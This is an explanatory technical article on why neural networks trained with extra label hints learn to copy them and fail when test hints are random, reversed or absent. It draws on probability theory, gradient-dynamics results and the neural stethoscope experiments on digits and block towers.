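# Spurious correlations between training hints and labels: why models copy hints and fail when the hints stop matching

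## What hints are and how they can mislead a model

A hint is extra information about the correct answer that a machine learning model receives along with its real input. For example, a neural network trained to name the handwritten digit in an image might also receive a second label with each image, a digit from 0 to 9. This second label is correct for most of the training images but random for the test images. In *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*, Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2019) built this setup from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, as a toy version of a biased dataset.

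If the second label is right on 99% of the training images, a network can get 99% of them right by copying that label and ignoring the image. Copying is much easier to learn than reading handwriting. At test time, the same network is right about one time in ten, which is no better than guessing, even though the images are just as legible.

The main task is what the designers want the model to predict from the real input, here the digit in the image. The hint is the second label. Hint quality, written q, is the share of training examples whose hint matches the correct label, so q = 1 means the hints are always right in training and q = 0.5 means they are right half the time. The identity shortcut is the learned rule "output the hint unchanged", which ignores the real input.

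Whenever q is below 1, the training set contains some conflict examples, on which the hint and the real input point to different labels, such as a picture of a 3 with the hint 8. These are the only training examples on which copying the hint gives the wrong answer. At q = 0.99, ten of every thousand images are conflict examples. At q = 1 there are none, so a network that copies the hint fits the training labels as well as one that reads the image.

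In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new examples drawn in the same way as the training data, hints included. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on examples drawn differently. A network that only copies the hint has an in-distribution accuracy of q, the fraction of examples whose hint matches the label. People usually test a model on a random part of the available data that they set aside. This test measures only in-distribution accuracy, so a copying network passes it.

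The link between hint and label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. In their survey *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) explain that such links are called spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. Another survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), instead defines a correlation as spurious if it involves a feature that is irrelevant to the intended solution, even if the correlation is perfect. Its standard example is a classifier that should tell waterbirds from landbirds by looking at the bird, but relies on whether there is water in the background. The background would be relevant if the designers had wanted a judgment based on habitat. By the same reasoning, copying a hint is harmless if the hint will always be present and correct, but becomes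 a problem when somebody relies on the network to do the main task.

### Why anyone supplies hints

One reason is that extra information is cheaper to get than labels. *In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studied how to predict things like land cover and cropland from satellite images. In some African countries, labels for such tasks are scarce because they depend on expensive ground surveys. Climate data from other satellites exist for every location and carry some signal about what grows there, so it seems wasteful not to use them.

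Another reason is that labels contain mistakes. *Transfer and Marginalize* (2022) proposes training on facts about the person who supplied each label, such as the annotator's ID, experience and time spent on the example, so that the network can attribute a strange label to the annotator instead of distorting what it has learned about the inputs to fit that label. These facts are called privileged information because they are available during training but not at test time, when there is no annotator. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues, 2023) found that privileged information helps most when it lets the network separate clean from mislabeled examples and gives it a shortcut for memorizing the mislabeled ones, which keeps the errors from affecting the rest of what the network learns. But when the privileged information was too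 predictive of the target label, these methods often did worse than the same kind of network without it.

Sometimes the hint is a rough first guess at the output. In *Hinted Networks*, Lamy-Poirier and Xu (2018) trained a network to predict a camera's position from an image. If the surroundings contain two identical hills, an image of one hill fits two camera positions, and a network trained in the ordinary way will predict a point somewhere between them, which matches neither. A coarse GPS reading would settle which hill it is. Lamy-Poirier and Xu made their training hints by adding random noise to the true position, but at test time they supplied entirely random positions. The network still beat its image-only counterpart on real datasets, largely because they fed each prediction back in as the next hint, so a bad first guess could improve over several rounds. A network can therefore still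 work when test hints don't match training hints. However, they warned that if the training hints are too close to the truth, the network may copy the hint and ignore the image, which is the identity shortcut again, with the noise level in the role of q.

Language models get hints for a different reason, which comes from reinforcement learning (training by reward). *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method in which the model makes several attempts at a question, and training strengthens the attempts that scored better than the others in the group. If every attempt fails, none stands out, and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often on hard questions. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of eight contains a success only about 8% of the time. Trainers therefore add a hint, often part of the solution,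 so that some attempts succeed, but the model gets no hint at test time. Xia and colleagues contrast the hint "try factoring the left-hand side", which suggests a strategy the model might have found anyway, with a hint that writes out the factorization. Correct answers that follow the second hint depend largely on it, and practicing with it is unlikely to help the model answer the question without a hint.

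### Where the hint enters

A hint can enter training as an auxiliary input, an extra feature the model receives alongside the real input. In the digit example, the hint is ten numbers, nine of them 0 and one of them 1, and the position of the 1 marks the hinted digit. A network that receives the hint can copy it.

Alternatively, the hint can serve as an auxiliary output, which the model learns to predict. Xie and colleagues first train a network to predict the extra information from the real input, hoping that the features it learns will also help with the main task. They then reuse those features to predict the main target. The finished model never takes the hint as input, so it cannot copy it. But if the features that predict the hint are misleading, the extra training pushes the model toward them, as Fuchs and colleagues saw in a task with towers of blocks.

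The hint can also be part of the real input, as an embedded cue. Fuchs and colleagues made a second version of the digit task in which the hint is a set of bright pixels in the image. Embedded cues also occur without anyone planting them. Jiang and colleagues cite pneumonia detectors that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays instead of signs of the disease. An embedded cue is harder to deal with than an auxiliary input because there is no separate channel to disconnect, and people may well not know the cue is there.

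Older papers use the word "hint" differently. In Yaser Abu-Mostafa's review *Hints* (1995), a hint is a property of the target function that the designers know independently of the training examples. *Generative Hints* (Dimnaku, Abu-Mostafa and Kavranoglu, 2025) still uses the word this way. Its examples are that flipping a photograph left to right does not change what is in it, and that a higher income, all else equal, lowers the probability that a borrower defaults. Training then penalizes the model for breaking the rule. In *FitNets* (Romero, Ballas and colleagues, 2014), a small "student" network is trained to imitate a larger "teacher", and the hint is the output of one of the teacher's hidden layers, which a middle layer of the student learns to predict. Neither kind of hint is a guess at the label that the model can copy to its output, so the identity shortcut does not arise.

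### Random, reversed and absent hints

How badly a copying network fails depends on what happens to the hint at test time. The hint may be random, as in the digit example, where it has no relation to the digit in the image. It may be reversed, so that it points away from the correct label, as in one set of Fuchs and colleagues' block towers. The network has to predict whether a whole tower will stand, but it may rely on a visual cue, which is whether each block would balance on the one below if nothing were on top of it. This cue always agrees with the right answer in one set of towers and always disagrees in another. The hint may also be absent, as it is for Xia and colleagues' language models and for any model trained with privileged information.

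If all ten digits are equally common in the digit task, a network that has learned only the identity shortcut would score as follows.

| Hint at test time | Relation to the correct digit | Accuracy of pure copying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | Agrees at rate q | q |
| Random | None | About 10% |
| Reversed | Always a wrong digit | 0% |
| Absent | No hint to copy | About 10% |

In the last row, the network has nothing to copy but still outputs something, perhaps the same digit every time, and is right about as often as that digit comes up. Real networks usually fall between pure copying and pure reading, and their accuracy can differ between conditions in less obvious ways. A reversed hint pushes the network toward a wrong answer, so it is the harshest test of dependence on the hint. Removing the hint doesn't push the network toward any answer, but it creates a kind of input that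 never occurred in training.

### How this differs from a change in the inputs

All of these are distribution shifts, meaning differences between the joint distribution of inputs, hints and labels in training and at test time. The best-known distribution shift, covariate shift, is different from these. Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, define it as a change in how often different inputs occur, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. In the digit task, this would happen if the test images came from people who slant their writing. The network might do badly on the unfamiliar shapes, but a rule that gave the right answer for a given image before would still do so.

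With hints this is no longer true. A scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 might come with the hint 7. In training, with q = 0.99, the answer is almost certainly 7, but at test time, when hints are random, 1 and 7 are about equally likely. The network receives the same input in both cases, but the correct degree of confidence is different. More training data of the same kind would not help with that scrawl, because following the hint is the correct policy in that data.

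Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, give a definition that fits. Write x for the image, h for the hint and y for the digit, P for probabilities in training and Q for probabilities at test time. A correlation shift is a change with

Q(y) = P(y) and Q(x | y, h) = P(x | y, h), but Q(h | y) ≠ P(h | y).

That is, each digit is as common as before, and images of a given digit with a given hint look the same. Only the relation between digit and hint has changed. The random and reversed conditions both fit this definition. In label shift, the other textbook case, the frequency of the digits changes but the distribution of what the network sees for each digit stays the same, so label shift does not cover these two conditions.

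An absent hint is closer to what *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) calls unseen data shift, where an attribute takes values at test time that never occurred in training. Here, the new value is "no hint".

### Hints and data leakage

A related problem is called data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from how people collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. One of their examples is a study that predicted high blood pressure from features that included the use of drugs to treat it. A patient who comes in for a first diagnosis is not yet taking the drugs, and the prediction is trivial for a patient who already takes them. The drug record behaves like a hint with a very high q.

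Leakage and misleading hints differ mostly in where the error shows up. In a typical case of leakage, the test set has the same fault as the training set, so the reported accuracy is too high and nothing looks wrong until someone uses the model in practice. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list of such cases, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan treat failure to generalize to a different population as a related but distinct limitation. A deliberate hint is not in itself leakage, since the designers know it is there and may have good reasons for it. It becomes leakage when they measure accuracy with the hints present and report the result as the model's ability to do the main task.

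### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish which rule best fits the training data at a given hint quality q, and can prove that this rule fails once the hints change. Such proofs cover every dataset that meets their assumptions, but the assumptions tend to be strong (linear models or unlimited data, for instance), and a real network does not always learn the best-fitting rule. In a controlled experiment, the researcher sets q and keeps everything else fixed, so the cause of a drop in accuracy is clear, but the hints are simpler and cleaner than most of those in real use. Field data can show whether the problem occurs with information that people actually feed to their models, and how much accuracy they lose. The cause is much harder to identify from field data, because nobody chose q and often nobody knows it, and because real datasets often contain several types of shift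 at once, as *Change is Hard* (2023) points out.

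## Theory: why fitting the training data means following the hint

Training pushes a network's predicted probabilities toward the label frequencies in the training data. With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, they approach P(y | x, h), the probability of label y given image x and hint h in training. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. No predictor has a lower expected cross-entropy than P(y | x, h) on new examples from the same source. How much this predictor relies on the hint depends on q.

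### How much a hint is worth

Suppose there are K classes, the hint is right with probability q whatever the correct label is, and a wrong hint is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 labels. Suppose also that hint and image are independent given the label. For pictures of a 3, this means that the handwriting carries no information about whether the hint is right. Bayes' rule then gives

P(y | x, h) ∝ P(y | x) · P(h | y).

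The first factor comes from the image and the second from the hint. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) derives essentially the same product, with one factor for a known dataset bias and one for the rest of the input.

P(h | y) equals q if y is the hinted label and (1 − q)/(K − 1) if y is any other label. The hint therefore multiplies the odds of the hinted label (the probability that it is correct divided by the probability that it is not) by the ratio of these two numbers. In logarithms,

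log-odds with the hint = log-odds from the image alone + log[q(K − 1)/(1 − q)].

The table gives this factor for ten digits. The last column is for a scrawl that looks like a 1 but comes with the hint 7. The image alone would give the 7 a probability of 5%.

| Hint quality q | Factor on the odds of the hinted digit | Added log-odds | Probability of the 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 5% |
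| 0.5 | 9 | 2.2 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 81 | 4.4 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 891 | 6.8 | 98% |
| 1 | Unbounded | Unbounded | 100% |

At q = 0.1 the hints are random and carry no information. A hint that is right half the time multiplies the odds of the digit it names by 9, because any particular wrong digit rarely appears as the hint. Raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this factor eleven times as large.

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, used the same rule to combine a network's probabilities with a label from a fallible person. They replaced the single number q with a confusion matrix, a table of how often people give label i when the correct label is j. A version with one accuracy figure for all classes, as in the formula above, fitted less well. They say that the independence assumption is unlikely to hold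 exactly, though the dependence looked fairly weak in both of their image datasets. If people mislabel the same blurry pictures that confuse the network, their labels add less information than the formula implies. The assumption is safe for the digit hints if the wrong hints come from a random number generator.

Using both sources is a good idea as long as the second stays as reliable as it was. On one of Kerrigan and colleagues' datasets, the people had an error rate of 4.62%, the network 6.10%, and the combination 2.85%.

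The formula also implies that hints matter little when images are clear. If an image makes a 3 a million times more likely than an 8, a hint that favors the 8 by a factor of 891 still leaves the 3 about 1,100 times more likely. The best predictor therefore uses the hint mainly when the image is ambiguous.

### A two-class example

Suppose there are two equally common classes and the image alone points to the correct one 90% of the time, with equally strong evidence in every image. The image then gives odds of 9 to 1. With K = 2, the hint gives odds of q/(1 − q), which is 19 to 1 at q = 0.95 and about 5.7 to 1 at q = 0.85. On a conflict example, the best rule follows whichever has the larger odds, which is the hint at q = 0.95 and the image at q = 0.85.

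| | q = 0.95 | q = 0.85 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best rule on conflict examples | Follow the hint | Follow the image |
| Accuracy with hints as in training | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy with random hints | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy if hints are right 5% of the time | 5% | 90% |

The best predictor switches abruptly from using the image to following the hint where hint quality q equals image accuracy, here 0.9. Raising q from 0.89 to 0.91 increases the best in-distribution accuracy only from 90% to 91%, but accuracy with random hints drops from 90% to 50%.

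The abruptness comes from assuming that all images are equally clear. Suppose instead that predicting from the image is 99% accurate for half of the images and 81% accurate for the other half, which still averages 90%. At q = 0.95, the best rule uses the image for the clear half and copies the hint for the rest. It scores 97% in training and 74.5% with random hints. The same rule is still best at q = 0.85, because the hint is more accurate than the unclear images, even though it is now less accurate than the images are on average. So with realistic images, the damage starts at a lower q and is less complete.

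Even when the hint never changes the best predictor's answer, it changes the predictor's confidence. In the original example at q = 0.85, the best predictor follows the image with 98% confidence when the hint agrees and 61% when it doesn't. If the hints become random, the predictor is just as accurate, but its probabilities are wrong because the correct confidence is now 90% in both cases.

### Why a better fit does not help

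One might hope that the failure comes from learning the training data badly, so that more data or a larger network would cure it. Write Q for probabilities at test time, as before, and m for the model's predictions. The expected cross-entropy at test time splits into two parts:

E_Q[−log m(y | x, h)] = H_Q(y | x, h) + E_Q[KL(Q(y | x, h) ‖ m(y | x, h))].

The first part is the entropy of the label at test time, which is the uncertainty that remains once you know the image, the hint and how reliable hints are at that point. No model can remove it. The second part is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct ones and is zero only if they match. As training data accumulate, m approaches the training conditional P(y | x, h), so the second part approaches the average divergence from Q(y | x, h) to P(y | x, h). This divergence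 depends on how the hints changed, and more training data will not reduce it.

For the two-class example at q = 0.95, a perfectly trained model has the following losses in bits (logarithms to base 2).

| Hints at test time | Entropy of the label | KL divergence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.67 | 1.14 |
| Right 5% of the time | 0.17 | 1.94 | 2.11 |

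A model that ignored the hint would lose 0.47 bits in every row. Using the hint cuts the training loss by almost two thirds but more than doubles the loss with random hints, to 1.14 bits. With random hints, the perfectly trained model therefore does worse than one that always assigns 50% to each class, which would lose 1 bit. In the last row, the entropy is as low as in training because a hint that is nearly always wrong is as informative as one that is nearly always right. Almost all of the loss in that row comes from the model treating the hint as if it were still nearly always right.

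Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, proved a general version. Counting only the KL part as error, they show that the sum of training and test error has a positive lower bound whenever the probability of the label given the input differs between training and test. A sufficiently flexible model fitted by maximum likelihood (equivalent to minimizing cross-entropy) drives its training error to zero, so its test error must be positive. This error is in the predicted probabilities and does not imply a loss of accuracy. The model at q = 0.85, for example, is wrongly confident but still gets 90% right.

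More data can even make things worse. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. In their idealization, a network trained on N examples ends up with the model p that minimizes

L(p) + N · E[KL(P(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))],

where x is now everything the network receives and L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model itself. With few examples the first term dominates and a simple rule wins. With many, the second term dominates and the best-fitting rule wins, however complicated it is. If the simple cue predicts the label less well than the real features, more data moves the network away from the cue. But if the cue adds information that the real features lack, more data eventually moves the network toward it.

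To test this, they trained networks to tell small digits from large ones in images that also contained a color and a watermark, both correlated with the label. The watermark was highly predictive but hard to learn, since the network had to memorize many separate patterns. Reliance on the digit's shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data, then fell as the networks learned to use the watermark. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across configurations, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts an abrupt change. Limited data kept these networks from relying on the watermark because it was complicated, but it would not keep a network from learning the identity shortcut, which is a very simple rule.

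### When every hint is right

At q = 1 the log-odds formula breaks down. For a clear picture of a 3 with the hint 8, it multiplies the image's near-zero odds for an 8 by infinity. No such example occurs in training, so the training distribution does not define an answer. If the images are clear, reading and copying tie on the training labels, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. (If some images are misleading, only the hint is right on those, and the tie breaks in its favor.)

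Federici and colleagues likewise note that, without further assumptions about the learner, their bounds imply nothing about a model's predictions on inputs that have zero probability in training. Inputs without a hint have zero probability in training at any value of q, so this limitation applies to them.

The network's behavior on a conflict example then depends on its inductive bias, the preferences built into its architecture and training method. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the second term of the description-length formula is zero for both, and the simpler rule has the shorter total description length at every N. Marty and colleagues measure a rule's simplicity by how quickly a network learns it as examples come in. By that measure, the identity shortcut is far simpler than reading handwriting.

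Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, discuss a thought experiment in which a network learns from a chess book where a red arrow marks the best move in every position. The network can reach zero training loss by learning either to play chess or to follow the arrows. With no other knowledge, it typically learns to follow the arrows. The book contains all the information needed to learn both, so they think the problem is that the network doesn't also learn chess, not that it learns the arrows.

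### Gradient starvation

When the images are clear and q is below 1, the conflict examples mean that only reading the image gets every label right, so the best predictor ignores the hint. Trained networks often rely on the hint anyway, partly because of how cross-entropy distributes its gradients, which determine the direction each weight moves.

Take two classes and a network whose output is the sum of a part computed from the hint and a part computed from the image. On each example, the gradient that reaches either part is proportional to the probability that the network currently gives to the wrong label. At the start this is about 0.5 everywhere. Copying is quick to learn, so the hint part soon gives the hinted label a probability of q. The wrong label then has probability 1 − q on the examples with correct hints, which make up a share q of the data, and probability q on the rest. The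 average is

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

which is 0.18 at q = 0.9, about 0.02 at q = 0.99, and zero at q = 1. At q = 0.99 the image part receives about one twenty-fifth of the push toward reading digits that it had at the start, and half of that push comes from the 1% of examples that are conflict examples.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term gradient starvation. In its setting, one feature appears in every example of a class and a second feature appears in only some. Once the network detects the frequent feature, it learns the rarer one much more slowly.

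Pezeshki and colleagues defined feature i as starving feature j if making i stronger reduces the network's response to j at the end of training. They proved that this happens under cross-entropy with a small weight penalty whenever two features differ in strength and the training data couple them. The proof covers two classes, two features and very wide networks, whose output is nearly linear in their weights. In a small demonstration, they trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescent-shaped sets of points. When they moved the sets slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network barely used the vertical coordinate. Longer training, dropout, other regularizers and a different optimizer did not fix this.

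Their best-known test, Colored MNIST, is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. The network must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, and the digit's color agrees with the label 85% of the time across the training data. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on test images whose color agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A network that saw the same images in gray scored 73.0%. But with that much label noise, shape can match the label at most 75% of the time. By the rule from the two-class example, the best predictor for this training set therefore follows the color, which explains the network's failure without starvation.

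A network can learn to follow the hint even when the real input fully determines the label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a network with one hidden layer whose input is a string of d bits. The label depends on whether the first two bits differ, which no linear rule can compute. The third bit is in effect a hint that agrees with the label at rate q, and the remaining bits are noise. The paper proves that training has two phases. First, the network's weight on the hint grows exponentially, while its weights on the real signal grow from a much smaller start. Then the network fits most examples so well by using the hint that the gradient for the signal becomes exponentially small. After enough examples to learn the task without the hint (up to a small factor, in one version of the theorem), the network is right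 on nearly every example with a correct hint and wrong on nearly every conflict example. Each training step uses fresh examples, so memorization plays no part.

The proof requires the share of conflict examples to shrink toward zero as d grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar held that share fixed in simulations and made it large enough, the network eventually learned the real signal but also kept its weight on the hint. They also analyzed a simplified model of a single neuron, in which the signal grows at a rate of 2q(1 − q) · log[q/(1 − q)]. This is the average gradient derived above times the log-odds of a two-class hint. The rate is 0.40 at q = 0.9, 0.09 at q = 0.99 and 0.014 at q = 0.999. So in this model the network eventually learns the signal whenever q is below 1, but learning takes longer as q approaches 1.

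### Geometric and statistical skews

Slow learning of complicated features doesn't fully explain why models rely on hints, because they also do so when the real features are easy to learn. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) defined "easy-to-learn" tasks, removing every complication they could. In these tasks, the real features determine the label completely and have the same distribution in training and at test time. The hint takes only two values in training, is independent of the real features given the label, and enters as a separate input. A two-class version of the digit task with clear images nearly meets these conditions. Nagarajan et al. found two ways linear classifiers can fail on these tasks.

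One reason models follow the hint involves the max-margin classifier, which is the one with the smallest weights that still gives every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. Gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches this classifier if training goes on long enough and a linear classifier can get every training example right. Separating many images by this margin takes larger weights than separating a few, probably because a larger set contains more hard cases. A classifier that uses only the image therefore needs large weights. It can instead put some weight on the hint, which gets most examples right, and add image weights just large enough to get the few examples where the hint conflicts with the label right. This takes smaller weights overall, so the max-margin classifier uses the hint. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew.

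Let r be the size of the image weights needed for the conflict examples alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. With hint values of ±1, the informal version of their theorem says that the weight w on the hint satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r = 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Reversing a hint then moves the output by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example that had an output of 1. As q approaches 1, the conflict examples disappear, r goes to zero and the lower bound on w approaches 1. If r = 0.8, w is at most 0.25. The theorem assumes that larger sets need larger weights. The researchers checked this assumption on digits and on photographs of objects but did not derive it.

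The second failure occurs even without a geometric skew. Suppose the image is a single number equal to the label, +1 or −1, and the hint is another such number. The max-margin classifier then ignores the hint at every q below 1. But gradient descent starts by treating all examples alike, and its first steps push the weight on the hint in proportion to 2q − 1. Later steps undo this extremely slowly, because by then the loss is small and so are the gradients. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. They proved that after training time t, the hint's share of the output relative to the image's is at most of the order of

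log[q/(1 − q)] / log t,

with a similar lower bound that also rises with q. The numerator is again the two-class log-odds of the hint. Because of the logarithm in the denominator, halving the hint's influence means squaring the training time, say from a thousand steps to a million. The theorem is for linear classifiers, a close relative of cross-entropy called exponential loss, and infinitely small steps.

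To test whether statistical skew affects real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a training set in which every image appeared twice, once with a correct hint and once with a wrong one. They then copied the correctly hinted examples until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Exact copies leave the geometry unchanged, so any extra reliance on the hint must come from the frequencies. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were more sensitive to changes in the hint, on both digits and photographs. For linear classifiers on easy tasks, they also showed that the reliance disappears when geometric and statistical skews are both absent. They don't claim this for deep networks on harder tasks, where they expect other failures too.

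*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a linear model that used the hint for most training examples and memorized the conflict examples from noise in their inputs. Each input had 300 numbers. One equaled the label, one was a hint that was right 90% of the time in training, and the other 298 were noise. The hint was scaled up tenfold, so a small weight on it had a large effect. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 examples, the model got every training example right, but it scored below 40% on test data where the hint was right only 10% of the time. A single weight on the first number would have scored 100% on both. On new examples, the model was right about 90% of the time when the hint was correct and about 30% when it was not.

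The max-margin classifier provably depends more on the hint than on the perfect feature if fewer than a tenth of the examples are conflict examples, there are enough noise inputs, and the hint is scaled up enough. The result also holds for models with fewer weights than training examples, so it doesn't require the extra capacity to memorize that larger models have.

The scaling matters because the theory so far treats hints as differing only in reliability. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines reliability and strength in one condition. In its toy linear model, what the model learns changes when the hint's strength times (2q − 1) exceeds the real feature's strength. At q = 0.95, a hint as strong as the real feature falls just short of this threshold, while one twice as strong easily exceeds it. A clean row of ten numbers beside a handwritten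 digit is a very strong hint in this sense.

Real networks can learn a spurious cue from very few examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class in datasets of 50,000 to 60,000 images. With the most visible random pattern, one to three such images were enough for networks to associate the pattern with the class, even though they also had thousands of ordinary images of that class to learn from. Adding the pattern to test images then noticeably raised the predicted probability of the class much more often than it did for networks trained without the pattern. Accuracy on unmodified test images hardly changed, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

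### Attraction to a hint without failure

A model can put some weight on the hint without failing. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) separates three questions that people often confuse: whether training pulls a model toward the hint, whether the model then follows it on conflict examples, and whether this hurts performance at test time. The model is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Its two inputs, an image signal and a hint, are each +1 or −1.

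If the image signal is always right, training still puts some positive weight on the hint whenever q is above one half. But the weight on the image stays larger, so the model makes no errors at test time whatever the hints are, though reversed hints make it less confident.

This result is consistent with that of Puli and colleagues, who also gave a linear model a perfect feature, because the two models differed in what else they could use. In Li's model, the hint is no stronger than the image signal and there are no noise inputs from which to memorize the conflict examples, so the model can get them right only by using the image. The penalty also matters because it gives training a definite end point. Without it, gradient descent stopped early would show the statistical skew.

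If the image signal is sometimes wrong, the model switches to copying the hint exactly when hint quality exceeds image accuracy. This is the threshold from the two-class example, and Li proves that it holds for the trained model at any penalty strength. The proof assumes unlimited data and independent errors in the hint and the image signal. Li also bounds the effect of sample size for a learner that only picks whichever of the two rules makes fewer training errors. With an image accuracy of 77.5% and a hint quality of 90%, this learner has at least a 99% chance of picking the hint after 600 examples, and more data brings that chance closer to 100%.

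Li simulated training with these two accuracies to see whether copying then does any harm, and tested the resulting models on two kinds of new data. In the first, the hints were right 35% of the time, so a model that copied them did worse than a coin flip. In the second, the hints were right 85% of the time, and copying them was more accurate than reading the image.

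## The hint experiment on digits and its counterpart with block towers

One can measure how much a real network copies its hints by setting q in training, making the hints useless at test time, and checking whether the network's answers follow the hint or the real input. Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2018) did this with the handwritten digits in *Neural Stethoscopes*. The digits were a side experiment. The main experiment, on block towers, tested whether a network had learned some physics or only a visual cue. For both tasks they used a tool they called a neural stethoscope, which can measure how much information about a hint a network's features contain and can also make that information harder to use.

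### Hints as a separate input

In one version of the digit task, the network has two encoders, which turn raw input into numbers for later layers to use. The image encoder has two convolutional layers, which detect small local patterns, followed by two fully connected layers of 256 units. The hint encoder multiplies the ten-number hint by a single adjustable weight, w. The last layer, the decoder, receives both outputs and gives each digit a score.

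Since the decoder is a single layer, each score is the sum of a part from the image and a part from the hint. The log-odds of the best predictor have the same form, so the network can represent that predictor. It can also ignore the image, if the decoder's image weights are zero, or ignore the hint, if w is zero, and training determines which of these solutions it learns.

Fuchs and colleagues varied hint quality in training, up to q = 1. At test time, they compared the network's outputs with the correct digits and, separately, with the random hints. Accuracy alone would not distinguish a network that copies hints from one that had learned nothing, because both would score about 10%. If reading the image is 98% accurate, different strategies would score as follows.

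| What the network does | Agreement with the correct digit | Agreement with the hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads every image | 98% | About 10% |
| Copies every hint | About 10% | 100% |
| Copies for a random half of the images, reads the rest | 54% | 55% |
| Always outputs the same digit | About 10% | About 10% |

The study plots both scores as curves, one for each hint quality and averaged over 100 training runs, but doesn't list the numbers. Only q differs between curves, so any gap between them comes from the quality of the training hints. But the hint is about as easy to use as a hint can be, because it has the same format as the answer. Most MNIST digits are also clear, so for q below 1 any heavy copying would have to come from the way networks learn. The test hints were always random, so the experiment doesn't cover reversed or missing hints.

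### How the stethoscope works

A neural stethoscope is a small second network attached to a hidden layer of the main one. Training works like this:

1. The encoder turns the input into hidden features, Z.
2. The decoder predicts the main label from Z. Its loss is L_y.
3. The stethoscope, which has two layers, predicts a second label from the same Z. Its loss is L_s. In the digit task, the second label is the hint.
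4. Each training step moves the stethoscope's weights so as to lower L_s, and the main network's weights so as to lower L_y + λL_s.

The stethoscope's own goal is therefore always to predict the hint. The number λ controls how L_s affects the encoder.

If λ is zero, the stethoscope has no effect on the main network. The stethoscope's accuracy then measures how easily a small network can predict the hint from Z. Fuchs and colleagues call this the analytic mode.

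If λ is positive, the encoder also learns features that make the hint easier to predict. This is the auxiliary mode, and it amounts to ordinary training with the hint as an auxiliary output.

If λ is negative, the main network's total loss falls when the stethoscope's predictions get worse, so the encoder changes Z to make them worse. The stethoscope then adapts to the new Z, and the encoder changes Z again. Fuchs, in *Learning Invariant Representations*, compares this adversarial mode to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce fake data and another learns to spot it.

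Negative λ discourages copying because the decoder reads the same features as the stethoscope. If a network trained only to find the hint in Z has trouble doing so, the decoder probably will too. With separate encoders, the stethoscope receives only the output of the hint encoder, which has a single weight, w, so shrinking w toward zero makes the hint harder to find. The hint disappears completely only when w is exactly zero. At w = 0.01, a decoder weight of 680 would still add 6.8 to the hinted digit's score, as the best predictor does at q = 0.99, but training would first have to build up that very large weight.

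In the adversarial mode, simply subtracting the stethoscope's loss works badly when the stethoscope is accurate. If there are two possible labels and the stethoscope gives the correct one a probability of 99%, the gradient of its loss at its output is only 0.01 in size. This barely pushes the encoder to hide the hint just when the hint is easiest to find. Fuchs and colleagues therefore added |λ| times the loss that the stethoscope would have if the labels were flipped. The gradient of that loss in the same example is 0.99 in size. However, the flipped-label loss is lowest when the stethoscope is confidently wrong, whereas a stethoscope with no information would be unsure.

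In the digit task with separate encoders, adversarial training suppressed the hint, and the classifier had to work from the image. A higher q should require a larger |λ|, since a better hint does more to lower L_y in training. The stethoscope is unnecessary for this particular problem, because anyone who knows that one input channel will be useless at test time can leave it out. The experiment is still a fair check that the mechanism works when it can't damage anything else, because the stethoscope never affects the image encoder here.

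### Hints in the pixels

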